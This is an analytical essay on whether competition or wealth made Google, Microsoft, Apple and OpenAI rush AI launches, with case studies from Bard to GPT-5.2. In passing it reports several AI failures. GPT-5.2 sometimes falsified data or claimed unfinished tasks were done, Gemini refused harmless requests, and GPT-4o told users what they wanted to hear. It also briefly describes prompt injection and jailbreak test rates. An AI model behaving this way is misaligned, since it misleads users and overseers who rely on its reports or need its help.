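Bard's launch caused no scandal like the one over Bing Chat's threats and declarations of love. The podcast *Hard Fork* described the public reaction as muted, mainly because people found Bard less impressive than ChatGPT. The largest documented loss was the fall in Alphabet's market value, which happened six weeks before the public could use Bard.

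There is no known case of Google's haste causing serious harm in the spring of 2023. The reviewers may still have been right. People who believe a false answer usually don't know it is false, so they don't report it. Dangerous answers may also have been so rare that none of the first users acted on one.

Ethics staff at Google told Bloomberg that speaking up had become futile now that releasing AI products came first. Several employees said that new rules for mailing lists and internal forums, officially meant to make discussion less toxic, were a way to police what they said. If staff stop reporting faults, Google loses information it would need for later products, however well Bard's first release turned out.

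### Did ChatGPT change the danger or the estimate of it?

Google was still very profitable in early 2023, and hallucination remained unsolved. The most obvious reason Google changed its policy is that a popular rival had arrived. But Google's managers also learned more from ChatGPT about what the public would tolerate.

Pichai hinted at this on *Hard Fork*, saying that Google had perhaps paid more attention to the ways language models go wrong, while users also saw their potential. He did not think OpenAI had been reckless to release ChatGPT, and he said it had a reasonable argument for giving society time to adapt. If Google had held LaMDA back because it feared for its reputation, it had a sensible reason to reconsider once 100 million people were happily using a chatbot that made things up. On this view, a careful company could have changed its mind without pressure from a competitor.

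The discovery that users forgive mistakes would explain why Google released a chatbot, but not why it set a deadline of 100 days or pushed its reviewers for quicker approval. Walker reportedly spoke to the council about a company priority, and the code red was a response to a rival's product. The telescope error also showed that the public might be less forgiving of Google than of OpenAI. If managers had been adjusting their plans only to what they learned about the company's reputation, that error should have slowed them down, but Google released Bard six weeks later.

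Pichai stated the problem most clearly when the podcast's hosts asked him about an open letter signed by more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders. The letter called for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Kevin Roose suggested that Pichai could email Google's engineers and tell them to take six months off. Pichai asked what such a pause would mean "if others aren't doing that", and said that it could not work without governments. He did not say that Google couldn't afford it.

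## Later launches at the same two firms: Gemini images, AI Overviews and Windows Recall

Google and Microsoft kept launching AI products with serious faults after the first shock of ChatGPT had passed, although both were earning much more by then. In February 2024 Google switched off part of an image generator three weeks after launching it. That May it began placing AI-written answers above its search results, and one of them recommended glue to keep cheese on a pizza. Microsoft planned to release Recall, a Windows feature that stores screenshots, in June 2024. After outsiders found security flaws, Microsoft withdrew the feature five days before the planned launch and spent months redesigning it.

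Alphabet (2026) and Microsoft (2026) reported the following profits.

| | Operating profit | Net profit |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, 2023 | $84.3bn | $73.8bn |
| Alphabet, 2024 | $112.4bn | $100.1bn |
| Alphabet, 2025 | $129.0bn | $132.2bn |
| Microsoft, year to June 2025 | $128.5bn | $101.8bn |
| Microsoft, year to June 2026 | $155.2bn | $133.7bn |

Operating profit is a better measure of what the businesses earned than net profit, which investment gains raised at Alphabet in 2025 and at Microsoft in its latest year. In 2024, Alphabet's operating profit was 50% higher than in 2022, the year of the code red, and the company spent another $62bn buying back its own shares. Microsoft made an operating profit of about $28bn in the quarter that ended in June 2024, when it delayed Recall, judging by the growth rates in Microsoft (2025).

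### Gemini's pictures of people

In February 2024 Google renamed its Bard chatbot Gemini and added image generation, using its Imagen 2 model. When some users asked for historical scenes, such as German soldiers in 1943, Gemini produced pictures of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. It also refused some harmless requests.

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) blamed Google's tuning of the feature. Google wanted to avoid the violent and sexual pictures and likenesses of real people that earlier image generators had produced. Because its users live all over the world, it also wanted the feature to show people of various ethnicities when asked for football players or someone walking a dog. But it had not accounted for requests where such variety was plainly wrong. The model had also become more cautious over time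 than Google intended, and it treated some innocuous requests as sensitive.

Google had apparently prepared for the known failures of image generators, but it missed a new one that its remedy had caused. Microsoft had similarly prepared Bing Chat for hate speech after Tay. Raghavan did not say whether anyone at Google had seen such pictures before the launch. If nobody had, Google did not knowingly release a faulty product, but its testing was poor. A few dozen requests for historical scenes would probably have exposed the problem, since users found it within three weeks.

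Google stopped Gemini from making any pictures of people and promised extensive testing before it restored the feature. About six months later, in late August 2024, it began restoring the feature for paying subscribers. Rivals offered such pictures throughout, so Google accepted a competitive disadvantage while it worked on the fault. The disadvantage was small, however, because Google earned its money elsewhere and the rest of the chatbot stayed online.

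Sundar Pichai told staff in a note that some of Gemini's responses were "completely unacceptable" (Michigan Public, 2024, citing NPR). He promised structural changes, better launch processes and more adversarial testing, or red-teaming. Less than three months later, Google launched AI Overviews.

### Glue on pizza

In March 2023, Jack Krawczyk assured Google's staff that Bard was not search. Fourteen months later, Google announced it was bringing AI-written answers to all its search users in the United States.

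AI Overviews use grounding, as Bing Chat did. A language model writes a short answer from web pages that Google's ranking systems have found, with links to the sources. Google said in *AI Overviews*, a post of 30 May 2024, that it had designed the system to show only information that top search results supported, and that Overviews therefore generally did not make things up as chatbots do.

The pizza answer came from a different weakness, which is that answers grounded in web pages can repeat false information from those pages. Someone on a discussion forum had jokingly recommended glue to make cheese stick to pizza. The search system found the post, and the language model repeated the advice as if it were serious.

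Another user asked how many rocks to eat. Hardly any serious pages address this question, a situation Google calls a data void. However, a maker of geological software had republished a satirical article about it on its website, and the Overview linked to the article and repeated its contents. A person would probably have noticed that the article was a joke, or at least questioned a software company as a source of dietary advice.

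Google said it had tested Overviews extensively, using red-teaming, samples of typical queries and a trial on part of its search traffic. It found them about as accurate as featured snippets, the older boxes that quote a web page. It also pointed out that many of the worst screenshots on social media were fake, including ones about smoking in pregnancy and leaving dogs in cars. Almost nobody had asked about eating rocks before the screenshots spread, so a sample of typical queries would not have included the question.

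This is a fair defence of the rock answer, but Google had other warnings. It had tested an earlier version publicly for months, and that version had struggled throughout to give accurate, relevant answers and credit its sources, according to Axios' *Big tech companies trip in race to take AI mainstream*. People are also well known to joke on internet forums. Google therefore released a product with a known kind of fault, though this is the weakest evidence that it cut corners. Axios found it hard to imagine that nobody inside either company had argued for caution, but unlike with Bard, no reviewer's objection to Overviews has become public.

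Axios suggested that Google was probably trying to hold off Perplexity and other companies that hoped to replace traditional search with AI. If so, the threat to Google's advertising business was still influencing its launches 18 months after ChatGPT appeared.

Google responded with more than a dozen technical changes. It limited the use of satire and forum posts, improved its detection of nonsensical questions, and restricted Overviews on queries where they had not helped, with further restrictions for health. It also reported that Overviews had violated its content policies on fewer than one in seven million unique queries where they appeared. Those policies cover harmful or obscene content. An Overview could get a company's founding date wrong without violating them, so the figure is a poor measure of ordinary accuracy.

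Outside measurements suggest that Google also showed Overviews much less often. BrightEdge, a company that helps websites appear in search results, found them on about 15% of searches in early June 2024, down from 40% to 50% at the launch, according to 9to5Google (2024). The 84% peak BrightEdge recorded during the earlier test included Overviews that users had to open or request themselves. By the end of June the share had fallen to 7%, according to Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews only show for 7% of queries, a new low*. Jay Peters reported in *Google’s AI results are showing up less frequently, a study found* that Google criticised BrightEdge's method. BrightEdge's data also showed Overviews citing the forums Reddit and Quora far less than before, which fits the changes Google had announced.

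Google later reversed this retreat and extended Overviews around the world, and by 2026 they had more than two billion users, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026). In the study's test that March and April, Overviews appeared for 13.7% of all queries but 64.7% of those phrased as questions. These figures are not directly comparable with BrightEdge's, because the share depends heavily on which queries a researcher chooses.

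The study also found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims in the Overviews, or about one in nine. Some of those claims may still have been true, and the Overviews may also have repeated errors from the pages they cited. But the result is hard to reconcile with Google's statement in 2024 that Overviews were designed to show only what top results supported. LaMDA did worse in a 2022 test, but the two tests differed too much to measure the improvement exactly.

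False answers may now cost Google more. Bonk (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*, reported in June that a German court had held the company liable for false statements in AI Overviews. Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, wrote that by October two German courts were treating AI answers as the platform's own speech. Forrester also described how a system can mix up different people or companies and combine true facts into a false answer about one of them. A person harmed by such a mistake has good reason to sue a rich company, and Askell and colleagues expected that pressure to make established firms careful. The rulings came two years after Google launched the product.

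### What Recall recorded

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 as a feature of Copilot+ PCs, a new kind of Windows computer with a chip for running AI programs. Recall took frequent pictures of the screen and analysed them on the computer itself. Users could search for something they remembered seeing, such as a website or a presentation, without knowing where they had seen it. Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) compares Recall to a private "photographic memory". The company planned to release a preview to all owners of these computers on 18 June.

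The security researcher Kevin Beaumont got Recall to run on an older machine and explained how it worked in *Stealing everything you've ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC*. Every few seconds it took a screenshot, extracted the words and saved them as plain text in a database in the user's folder. The disk's encryption would protect that database if somebody stole the computer while it was switched off. But once the user had logged in, Windows decrypted the files for any program the user ran, including malware.

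Criminals already use programs called infostealers, which automatically copy saved passwords from infected computers. Beaumont tried one with Recall. Microsoft's security software detected it but took more than ten minutes to respond, and by then the program had already taken the Recall data. Several days of text took up only about 90 kilobytes, so a thief could have copied months of it in seconds.

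The database also kept things that users had tried to delete. For example, if someone sent a message set to disappear after a day, the recipient's computer could store its text indefinitely. Beaumont found that Recall recorded financial information, and that another person with an account on the same computer could read the database. Privacy specialists were extremely worried about the effect on victims of domestic abuse. Microsoft called the feature optional, but it was on by default, and users had to click through several options to turn it off.

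Beaumont had worked at Microsoft and had praised its new security policy in a blog post that same month, so a grudge is unlikely. He withheld technical details to give the company time to act and advised it to "recall Recall". Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, built a tool called TotalRecall that showed how easily someone could extract the data.

### Why Microsoft could wait

Microsoft first tried to keep Recall's launch date. On 7 June it announced that Recall would be off by default, that users would have to prove their identity to search their history, and that the company would encrypt the search index. Six days later it withdrew Recall from the general launch and said that volunteers in its Windows testing programme would try it first.

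Microsoft then rebuilt Recall, and its *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) describes the new design. Windows encrypts each screenshot and handles the keys inside an enclave, a part of the computer's memory that other programs cannot read. The user unlocks Recall with a face or fingerprint, and the permission expires after a time. A filter is meant to leave out passwords and card numbers, and users can remove Recall completely. Microsoft's attack specialists spent months reviewing and testing the feature, and an outside security firm reviewed it separately.

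Microsoft gave volunteers the new version of Recall on 22 November 2024, according to its *Previewing Recall with Click to Do on Copilot+ PCs with Windows Insiders* (2024). General release began in April 2025, ten months later than planned. The delay was much longer than OpenAI is known to have asked for with Bing Chat.

Microsoft was very rich on both occasions, so money alone cannot explain why it delayed Recall but not Bing Chat. The competition was different. Microsoft's managers believed that a lead of a few weeks over Google might matter for Bing Chat. Recall was supposed to give buyers something they could not get from Apple or anyone else, as Axios observed, and no rival was about to launch an equivalent. The new computers also went on sale on schedule without Recall. Beaumont predicted that few customers, if any, would complain about the wait.

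Recall's fault was also easier to demonstrate than the chatbot's. Anyone with the Recall software could open its database and read it, and researchers had shown customers the danger before they could use the product. With the earlier chatbot, OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about GPT-4 in private, and nobody could have predicted exactly what the chatbot would say to a columnist.

Microsoft was also trying to recover from a security scandal. In May 2024 Satya Nadella had emailed all staff telling them to "Do security" whenever it conflicted with another priority. Brad Smith, the company's president, was testifying to Congress about a "cascade of security failures" around the time of the delay, and Microsoft had tied executives' pay to security goals, according to the Indian education site SATHEE. Releasing Recall unchanged that week would have undermined these promises.

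These reasons all applied at once, so it is hard to know which mattered most. Microsoft's spare money probably helped once managers had decided to wait, because the company could pay for months of redesign without needing sales of the feature. But the same money had not stopped Microsoft from approving and announcing the original plan for an unencrypted database of everything on a customer's screen.

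In April 2026, PC Perspective's *Stealing Your Data Via TotalRecall Reloaded Is A Feature, Not A Bug?* reported that Hagenah had found a way to take data from the redesigned Recall by inserting code into a Windows program that handles the data outside the secure database. An attacker who can already run software on the computer could intercept screenshots and text without administrator rights, even after the user has closed Recall. Microsoft does not regard this as a flaw, and its 2024 design did treat programs outside the enclave as untrusted.

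### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its late safety report

In late March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model so far, without a model card. Model cards describe a model's abilities, limits and safety test results. Outsiders rely on them because they usually cannot examine the tests themselves.

Google had promised such reports three times, according to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025). At the White House in July 2023, it agreed to publish one for every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art. The report was to cover safety evaluations, adversarial tests and effects on society such as bias. Google accepted similar duties under a G7 code of conduct that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In Seoul, it also agreed to explain what part governments and other outsiders played in assessing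 risks.

Google told Nolan and Kahn on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that the documents were "forthcoming". A week later it had not published them. The company did not answer questions about whether it had given the model to the British or American government institutes that test AI systems, although it had shared earlier Gemini models with the British institute. It published a model card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release.

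The promises Nolan and Kahn quote set no deadline, so Google could argue that it kept them. But a safety report is most useful before millions of people start using a model, and a developer can add to the harm by asking the public to trust tests that nobody outside the company can check. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, compared the practice to bringing a car or plane to market and looking into its safety later. That comparison would be unfair if Google finished its tests before release, as it said it did.

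A late report also differs from the failures with Bard, where Google reportedly set aside its reviewers' advice. There is no evidence that Google skipped a test of Gemini 2.5 Pro or overruled anyone who objected. The lapse is informative mainly because Google could easily have avoided it, either by having a few more people write up the results in time or by holding the model for three weeks.

OpenAI, which was still losing money, had also released its Deep Research tool weeks before publishing the safety report for it, and critics found Meta's report on its Llama 4 models too short. Since profitable and loss-making companies both fell short on safety reporting, profits seem to have made little difference. Wachter blamed growing pressure to be first, and Nolan and Kahn noted that the Trump administration had signalled a lighter approach to regulation.

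Google's leaders have since spoken of speed as an achievement. In October 2025, when Alphabet reported quarterly revenue of $100bn for the first time, Pichai said that "we're shipping at speed" and gave a global rollout in search as an example, according to Alphabet (2025). The following July, he told investors that Google had been adding features to the Gemini app "at an incredible clip".

However, Google did not release everything at once. In the same *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) said that two smaller models had come out the day before, while the larger Gemini 3.5 Pro was still in testing. Google may have been checking the larger model for dangers or improving its answers. It may also have been waiting for enough computing power, since Pichai said that demand exceeded what the company could supply.

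## Two contrasting firms: Apple delays Siri, and OpenAI declares its own code red

Apple was about as rich as Google, but chatbots were less of a threat to its main business, selling iPhones. In March 2025 it postponed an AI version of Siri, its voice assistant, and did not release it until September 2026. OpenAI was losing money and feared that Google would overtake it. It declared a code red in December 2025 and released a new model, GPT-5.2, ten days later, although some employees had asked for more time.

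### The Siri that Apple promised

Apple announced the new Siri in June 2024 as part of Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its devices. The assistant would search a user's messages and apps to answer questions such as "When is Mom's flight landing?"

In *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features* (Daring Fireball, 2025), the blogger John Gruber explained why this was difficult. The assistant has to find the right message, ignore messages about older trips and look up the flight's current status. A mistake at any step can send the user to the airport at the wrong time. For example, an assistant that got each step right 90% of the time would give the right answer only about 73% of the time.

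Apple released its first AI features in October 2024, without the new Siri. In March 2025 it told Gruber that the missing features would take longer than it had thought and that it expected to deliver them "in the coming year". iDownloadBlog's *Apple’s Friday news drop confirms AI-infused Siri has been delayed until 2026* pointed out that the statement gave no reason. Apple also took down a 2024 video advertisement for the new Siri, according to Axios' *Delays cast a cloud over Apple Intelligence* (2025). Customers sued the company for false advertising.

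Apple's managers were more open with their own staff. Willison (2025) quotes a Bloomberg report on an internal meeting where a Siri executive named Walker blamed the delay on quality problems, saying the technology worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time. Walker added that the features were not ready for the public, "even though our competitors might have launched them".

Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, gave a similar reason in public that June. In Tom's Guide's *Apple WWDC Interview*, he said Apple had designed two versions of the underlying system. Apple built its demonstrations on the simpler one and spent months improving it, but could not make it good enough, so it moved to the second design in the spring. Peters's *Craig Federighi confirms Apple’s first attempt at an AI Siri wasn’t good* quotes a blunter assessment from another interview: "This just doesn’t work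 reliably enough to be an Apple product."

Apple's executives spoke only of reliability when they explained the delay, though they may also have considered privacy and safety. Gruber argued that Apple should be especially reluctant to release unfinished software that reads people's personal information. There was also a security reason to wait, because an assistant that reads email and acts on it is exposed to prompt injection, in which a stranger sends a message containing instructions for the assistant.

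### A hasty promise

Apple was hasty in promising the new Siri, though it was careful about releasing it. Federighi said the company had been highly confident in June 2024 that the first version would be ready by December, or by spring at the latest. It announced the features early because people wanted to know its plans for AI. Gruber believed that Apple would have waited another year to announce Apple Intelligence if the industry and Wall Street had not been so excited about AI.

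Competition therefore seems to have affected Apple too, but mainly its marketing. Because Apple never released the software, nobody missed a flight by relying on an unreliable assistant, but some customers may have bought a phone for features it did not have.

Apple's delay is more impressive than postponing a secret project would have been, because the company had to break an early public promise and withdraw an advertisement. It could have avoided some of the embarrassment by releasing a poor version on time and calling it a preview, as Google had called Bard an experiment.

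### Prudence or inability?

Apple's critics have a simpler explanation, that the company had nothing to release. Stuff's *Apple explains why the big Siri AI revamp took so long* mentions accusations that Apple had demonstrated features that were only concepts. Mike Rockwell, who took over the Siri team in 2025, disputed this in June 2026. According to TechRadar's *‘We tore it to the ground’*, he said Apple had built a working version on top of the old Siri in 2025 but scrapped it because it fell short of what the team wanted.

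Rockwell had an obvious interest in presenting a failure as a choice. Walker's figures are better evidence because they come from a private meeting and are unflattering. They suggest that Apple's software worked most of the time but failed far too often.

Google had released Bard even though more than a quarter of LaMDA's factual replies had lacked support in its tests. LaMDA's and Siri's failure rates are only roughly comparable, but Google's decision shows that a failure rate of this size did not force a company to wait. Apple had no good version of Siri in the spring of 2025 because it had been unable to build one, but that does not explain why it didn't release the bad version.

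Commercial judgement may be enough to explain Apple's delay. A chatbot that often gets facts wrong can still amuse people or help them draft a letter, but an assistant that gives the wrong arrival time fails at the one thing the user asked for, and the user soon finds out. Askell and colleagues expect the fear of losing customers to make firms careful when buyers can easily judge the product, as they can here.

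The new Siri came out with iOS 27 on 14 September 2026, according to AppleInsider's *iOS 27 is available to download to your iPhone right now* (2026). That was 18 months after Apple postponed it and 27 months after Apple first announced it. The Next Web's *Apple finally ships its AI do-over* describes how the system divides requests among models on the device, Apple's private cloud and a custom version of Google's Gemini with 1.2 trillion parameters. Apple's reliance on Gemini suggests that it had not managed to build a good enough model by itself.

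Apple now presents its slowness as a virtue. In June 2026 Federighi said that some companies "appear to be racing forward" without clear regard for the people AI is meant to serve. MacRumors' *Craig Federighi Swipes at AI Rivals Who Are 'Racing Forward'* (2026) took the remark to be aimed at OpenAI, Google and Meta. But by then Google's model was a large part of Apple's own product. Apple was able to wait partly because Google, which had hurried, was willing to sell it the model.

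Waiting does not seem to have hurt Apple much. Fortune (2026) reported that its shares were approaching record levels that June, helped by strong iPhone sales and the agreement with Google.

### Altman's memo

On 1 December 2025, thirteen days after Google released Gemini 3, Sam Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo declaring a code red. Google's new model had overtaken OpenAI's on LM Arena, a public website where people choose the better of two models' answers to the same question. Fortune (2025) noted that this reversed the roles of three years earlier, when Google declared a code red in response to ChatGPT.

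Altman called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). He wanted to pause side projects such as the video generator Sora for eight weeks, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reported that OpenAI also postponed advertising, an expanded shopping service and, to a lesser extent, AI agents.

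OpenAI had been counting on those projects to help it break even by 2030. A firm desperate for cash that winter would hardly have postponed them. OpenAI's managers seem to have worried more about losing users, and with them the income the company would need later. It had signed computing contracts worth up to $1.4 trillion, and the Journal wrote that it might be unable to pay for them if its rivals kept gaining.

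Google was a real but not immediate threat to OpenAI. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, while Google's Gemini app had 650 million monthly users, up from 450 million in July. Visits to ChatGPT's website fell in November for the second time that year, though the site still had more than four times as many visits as Gemini's. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and colleagues that Google might give Gemini away, which could destroy OpenAI's subscription business. Altman soon sounded calmer, saying that Gemini 3 had affected OpenAI's figures less than the company had feared, according to The Standard's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 after code red push*.

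OpenAI's use of the phrase "code red" is weak evidence of the mood there. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said it had declared several code reds before, whenever it wanted everyone to focus on one subject, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025).

One instruction in the memo did bear directly on safety. Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", which include people's one-click ratings and choices between two answers. OpenAI had relied heavily on such signals to train GPT-4o, an earlier model. Users loved GPT-4o, but it tended to tell them what they wanted to hear, and some people became delusional while using it for long periods. Families have sued OpenAI, alleging that it put engagement ahead of safety. How far the chatbot caused these delusions is still disputed.

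Some employees had warned early on that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe, people who worked on it told the Journal. Altman evidently believed OpenAI could now have the benefits without the worst effects. The company said it had changed its training so that user feedback would not carry too much weight, and that it balanced the feedback against expert review and extensive testing.

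### Did OpenAI rush GPT-5.2?

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, a month after GPT-5.1. The Journal reported that executives "overruled some employees who asked to push back the model’s release". According to its anonymous sources, these employees wanted the company to have more time to improve the model. The sources did not say that the employees worked on safety, thought the model dangerous, or wanted more time for tests. The reported objection to Bard, by contrast, came from two people whose job was to assess risks.

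Accounts of the GPT-5.2 release date also conflict. The Verge's sources said OpenAI had moved the release up from later in December, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI Reportedly Accelerates GPT-5.2 Release Following CEO's 'Code Red' Alert*. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, denied that the company had rushed. She said the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason it came that week, as Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*.

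OpenAI's executives also said that selected customers had been testing the model for several weeks. Matt Shumer, an outside tester, said he had had access since 25 November, six days before the memo. OpenAI therefore cannot have built GPT-5.2 in response to the code red. It could still have brought forward the release of a model that was already working, so Shumer's account does not refute The Verge's report.

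The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, often a severe critic of OpenAI, saw no sign of recklessness. In *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, he pointed out that the overruled employees might have been three people out of 25. If they only thought the model could be better, he argued, OpenAI did nothing obviously wrong by releasing it and improving the next one. He worried more about the pace and doubted that OpenAI could give every model proper attention if it released one each month.

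### What OpenAI tested

OpenAI published its safety results on the day of the release, in its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). A system card serves the same purpose as a model card, which Google had published about three weeks late for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The results cover two main versions of the model. Instant answers quickly, and Thinking works through a problem before it replies. OpenAI chose hard cases for many of the tests, so the failure rates are higher than they would be in ordinary use. The table gives some of the largest changes.

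| Test | Version | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable replies on mental health | Thinking | 68.4% | 91.5% |
| Acceptable replies to emotionally reliant users | Thinking | 78.5% | 95.5% |
| Safe behaviour when emails contain hidden instructions | Instant | 57.5% | 99.7% |
| Acceptable replies on hate | Instant | 89.7% | 80.2% |
| Safe replies to attempts to defeat its safeguards | Instant | 97.6% | 87.8% |
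| Deceptive replies in ordinary use | Thinking | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Made-up answers about a missing image, when told to give only an answer | Thinking | 34.3% | 88.8% |

GPT-5.2 was much better in the areas families had sued over. It was also far better at resisting instructions hidden in emails, which matters for any assistant that reads a user's messages. However, OpenAI had trained the model on similar attacks and could test only attacks it knew about.

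However, GPT-5.2 Instant gave unsafe replies to about 12% of attempts to defeat its safeguards, up from about 2%. OpenAI attributed some of the increase to errors by its automated grader, but accepted that the rest seemed real and said it would investigate for future updates. Releasing the model with a known fault is weak evidence that OpenAI cut corners. The model still did slightly better on this test than the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had used in October.

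Two outside organisations also tested the Thinking version. Apollo Research looked for deception and sabotage, and found that the model sometimes falsified data or pretended to have finished a task, but judged it unlikely to be capable of causing a catastrophe by scheming against people. The security company Irregular tested the model's hacking skills. OpenAI concluded from its own tests that the model was below its threshold for high risk in cybersecurity. OpenAI also applied its stricter safeguards for biological and chemical dangers as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model needed them.

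None of this suggests that OpenAI skipped its tests, which included measuring deception on conversations with real users before the release. But it did not disclose how long the testing took or how long it had planned to spend, so outsiders can't tell whether it cut anything short. They also can't use the good scores for emotional reliance to judge the effect of Altman's order to use more user signals, because testers already had the model before the memo.

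OpenAI delayed one product during the code red. It had promised an "adult mode" for December, but postponed it to early 2026 while it improved how it told teenagers from adults, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). Since OpenAI was making large losses, the delay suggests that a company can work carefully without spare profits. However, the delay probably cost little, and OpenAI already faced several lawsuits over harm to users. Its restraint was also incomplete, because GPT-5.2 Instant refused fewer requests for sexual text than its predecessor, and OpenAI had to add safeguards outside the model.

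### Comparing the two with Google

The table sets Apple and OpenAI beside Google before and after ChatGPT's release.

| | Google before ChatGPT | Google after ChatGPT | Apple, 2025 | OpenAI, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial slack | Very large | Very large | Very large | Little of its own, but investors' money |
| Threat to main business | Small | Large | Small so far | Large |
| Lead time | Apparently long | None | None in chatbots | Little or none |
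| Decision | Kept its chatbots private | Released Bard | Postponed Siri | Released GPT-5.2 |

Like Google after ChatGPT's release, Apple in 2025 was rich and had fallen behind in AI. The main difference was that a rival's better chatbot did not stop Apple from selling phones, because people could use ChatGPT on an iPhone. Altman said in December 2025 that OpenAI's real battle would be with Apple, and OpenAI was designing its own device, but that device was still up to two years away. Apple's case favours the view that a firm hurries when it fears for its main business. It also suggests that a firm with no lead over its rivals can still wait if its customers stay.

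OpenAI lacked Google's wealth, but both companies released a product quickly after a rival's success, Google's following ChatGPT, even though some employees objected. This again favours competitive threat over slack as the explanation. The comparison is limited, however, because there is much better evidence that Google set aside a warning about risk than that OpenAI did.

Microsoft's launch of Bing Chat fits this explanation less well, because the company had few search customers to lose and was hurrying to win more. Apple had no comparable opportunity, since the new Siri would mostly have served people who already owned its phones. The chance to gain customers may matter as much as the fear of losing them.

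These two cases cannot show whether a threat to a company's main business makes it rush, because the companies differed in too many other ways. The delayed version of Siri would have acted on private data, and it did not work well enough. Apple might have postponed it even if its main business had been in danger, or released it on time if the first version had worked. OpenAI's model worked, it was an update to an existing product, and the company already had a routine for testing such updates. By 2025 both companies had also seen what happened to Bard and Bing Chat.

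Isolating the effect of money would require a firm that was short of money but had no serious rival. If such a firm rushed its products while rich firms without serious rivals waited, financial slack would probably matter after all. OpenAI is not such a firm, because in December 2025 it was both losing money and losing ground to Google.

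## Why a rich firm may still hurry: the incentives and the evidence from other industries

A company that keeps testing a product may lose some customers to a rival, but launching now may release a faulty product that does harm. Having more money changes neither risk much, so a rich firm can have sound commercial reasons to hurry.

### A rule for when to launch

Suppose a manager cares only about the company's expected profit, and so weighs each possible gain or loss by its probability. Launching early then pays if

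Δp × s × V > Δq × H

Here V is the value of the threatened business, and s is the share the company would lose to a successful rival. Launching early reduces the chance of that loss by Δp. It also leaves less time for testing, which raises the chance of a harmful failure by Δq. H is the cost of such a failure to the company.

A company's cash affects how much it should hurry only if a delay would endanger its survival. A startup with three months of money left cannot spend six months on testing, however damaging a failure would be. Alphabet could easily have paid for six months of testing in 2023, but that would not have stopped its users from trying ChatGPT.

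Δp depends partly on how far a company is ahead of its rivals. When no rival is close, waiting a few months hardly changes the chance of losing customers, so Δp is near zero and even a small H is a reason to wait. Google was in this position until November 2022, and a chatbot would also have displaced some of its search revenue. ChatGPT's success raised Δp sharply, while Google's cash stayed about the same.

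Suppose the threatened business, V, brings in $160bn a year, roughly what Google's search business did. If a successful rival would take 5% of that, or $8bn, and launching early makes this ten percentage points less likely, the early launch is worth $800m on average. If it also makes a harmful failure 20 points more likely, waiting is better only if the failure would cost more than $4bn, because 20% of $4bn is $800m. For a company with a threatened business of $1.6bn and the same percentages, the threshold is $40m.

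The percentages are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. The $160bn is also revenue, not profit. At Alphabet's 2022 margin of 26%, the same business would earn about $42bn a year in profit, and the $4bn figure would fall to about $1bn. But customers who leave may stay away for years, and four years of lost profit would bring the figure back to about $4bn.

The rule also applies to business that a company hopes to win. Microsoft estimated that each percentage point of the search market was worth about $2bn a year, so a gain of ten points would be worth about $20bn. If launching first raised the chance of that gain by ten percentage points, it was worth about $2bn on average. With the same added risk of failure as in the Google example, Microsoft should have waited only if a failure would cost it more than about $10bn.

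Managers can easily overestimate the value of being first. Askell and colleagues point out that a company that enters a market later can learn from the leader's research and face less uncertainty about customers and regulation. Some researchers think these advantages often outweigh those of going first. Bing's failure to gain market share after its early launch is consistent with this view.

### What a failure costs, and who pays

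A famous company has more to lose from a scandal, so its H should be larger too. If H grows in proportion to the business, size no longer matters in the rule. In the example, $4bn is 2.5% of $160bn, and $40m is 2.5% of $1.6bn. Both companies should wait if a failure would cost them more than 2.5% of the business and hurry if it would cost less. Whether a firm hurries therefore depends on whether it has more to fear from a rival or from a failure, not on its size alone.

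It is misleading to compare the $800m gained by launching early with the roughly $100bn in market value that Alphabet lost after Bard's telescope error. A 20% chance of losing $100bn is worth $20bn, or 25 times the gain, which might suggest that Google had far more to fear from a failure. But the $800m is a single year's revenue, while a share price reflects many years of expected profits. Investors were also probably punishing Google in part for being slow, which was a reason to hurry.

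Wealth does raise H in one way, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. If a product does $1bn of damage, a startup with $10m can lose only $10m, while Alphabet might have to pay the full amount. A rich firm therefore has more reason than a startup to fear such an accident. Askell and colleagues note that this limit on losses may lead companies to give too little weight to the worst disasters. Alphabet would have the same reason to do so if the damage were more than it could pay.

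H also leaves out harm to other people unless the company pays for it. Suppose a failure would do $20bn of harm in total but cost the company only $2bn in lawsuits and lost sales. The company in the Google example would launch early, because $2bn is below its $4bn break-even point. Launching early would add $4bn to the total expected harm, five times what the company gained. Askell and colleagues give the example of people losing trust in what they read online, a harm so widespread that a court could not easily hold one developer liable for it.

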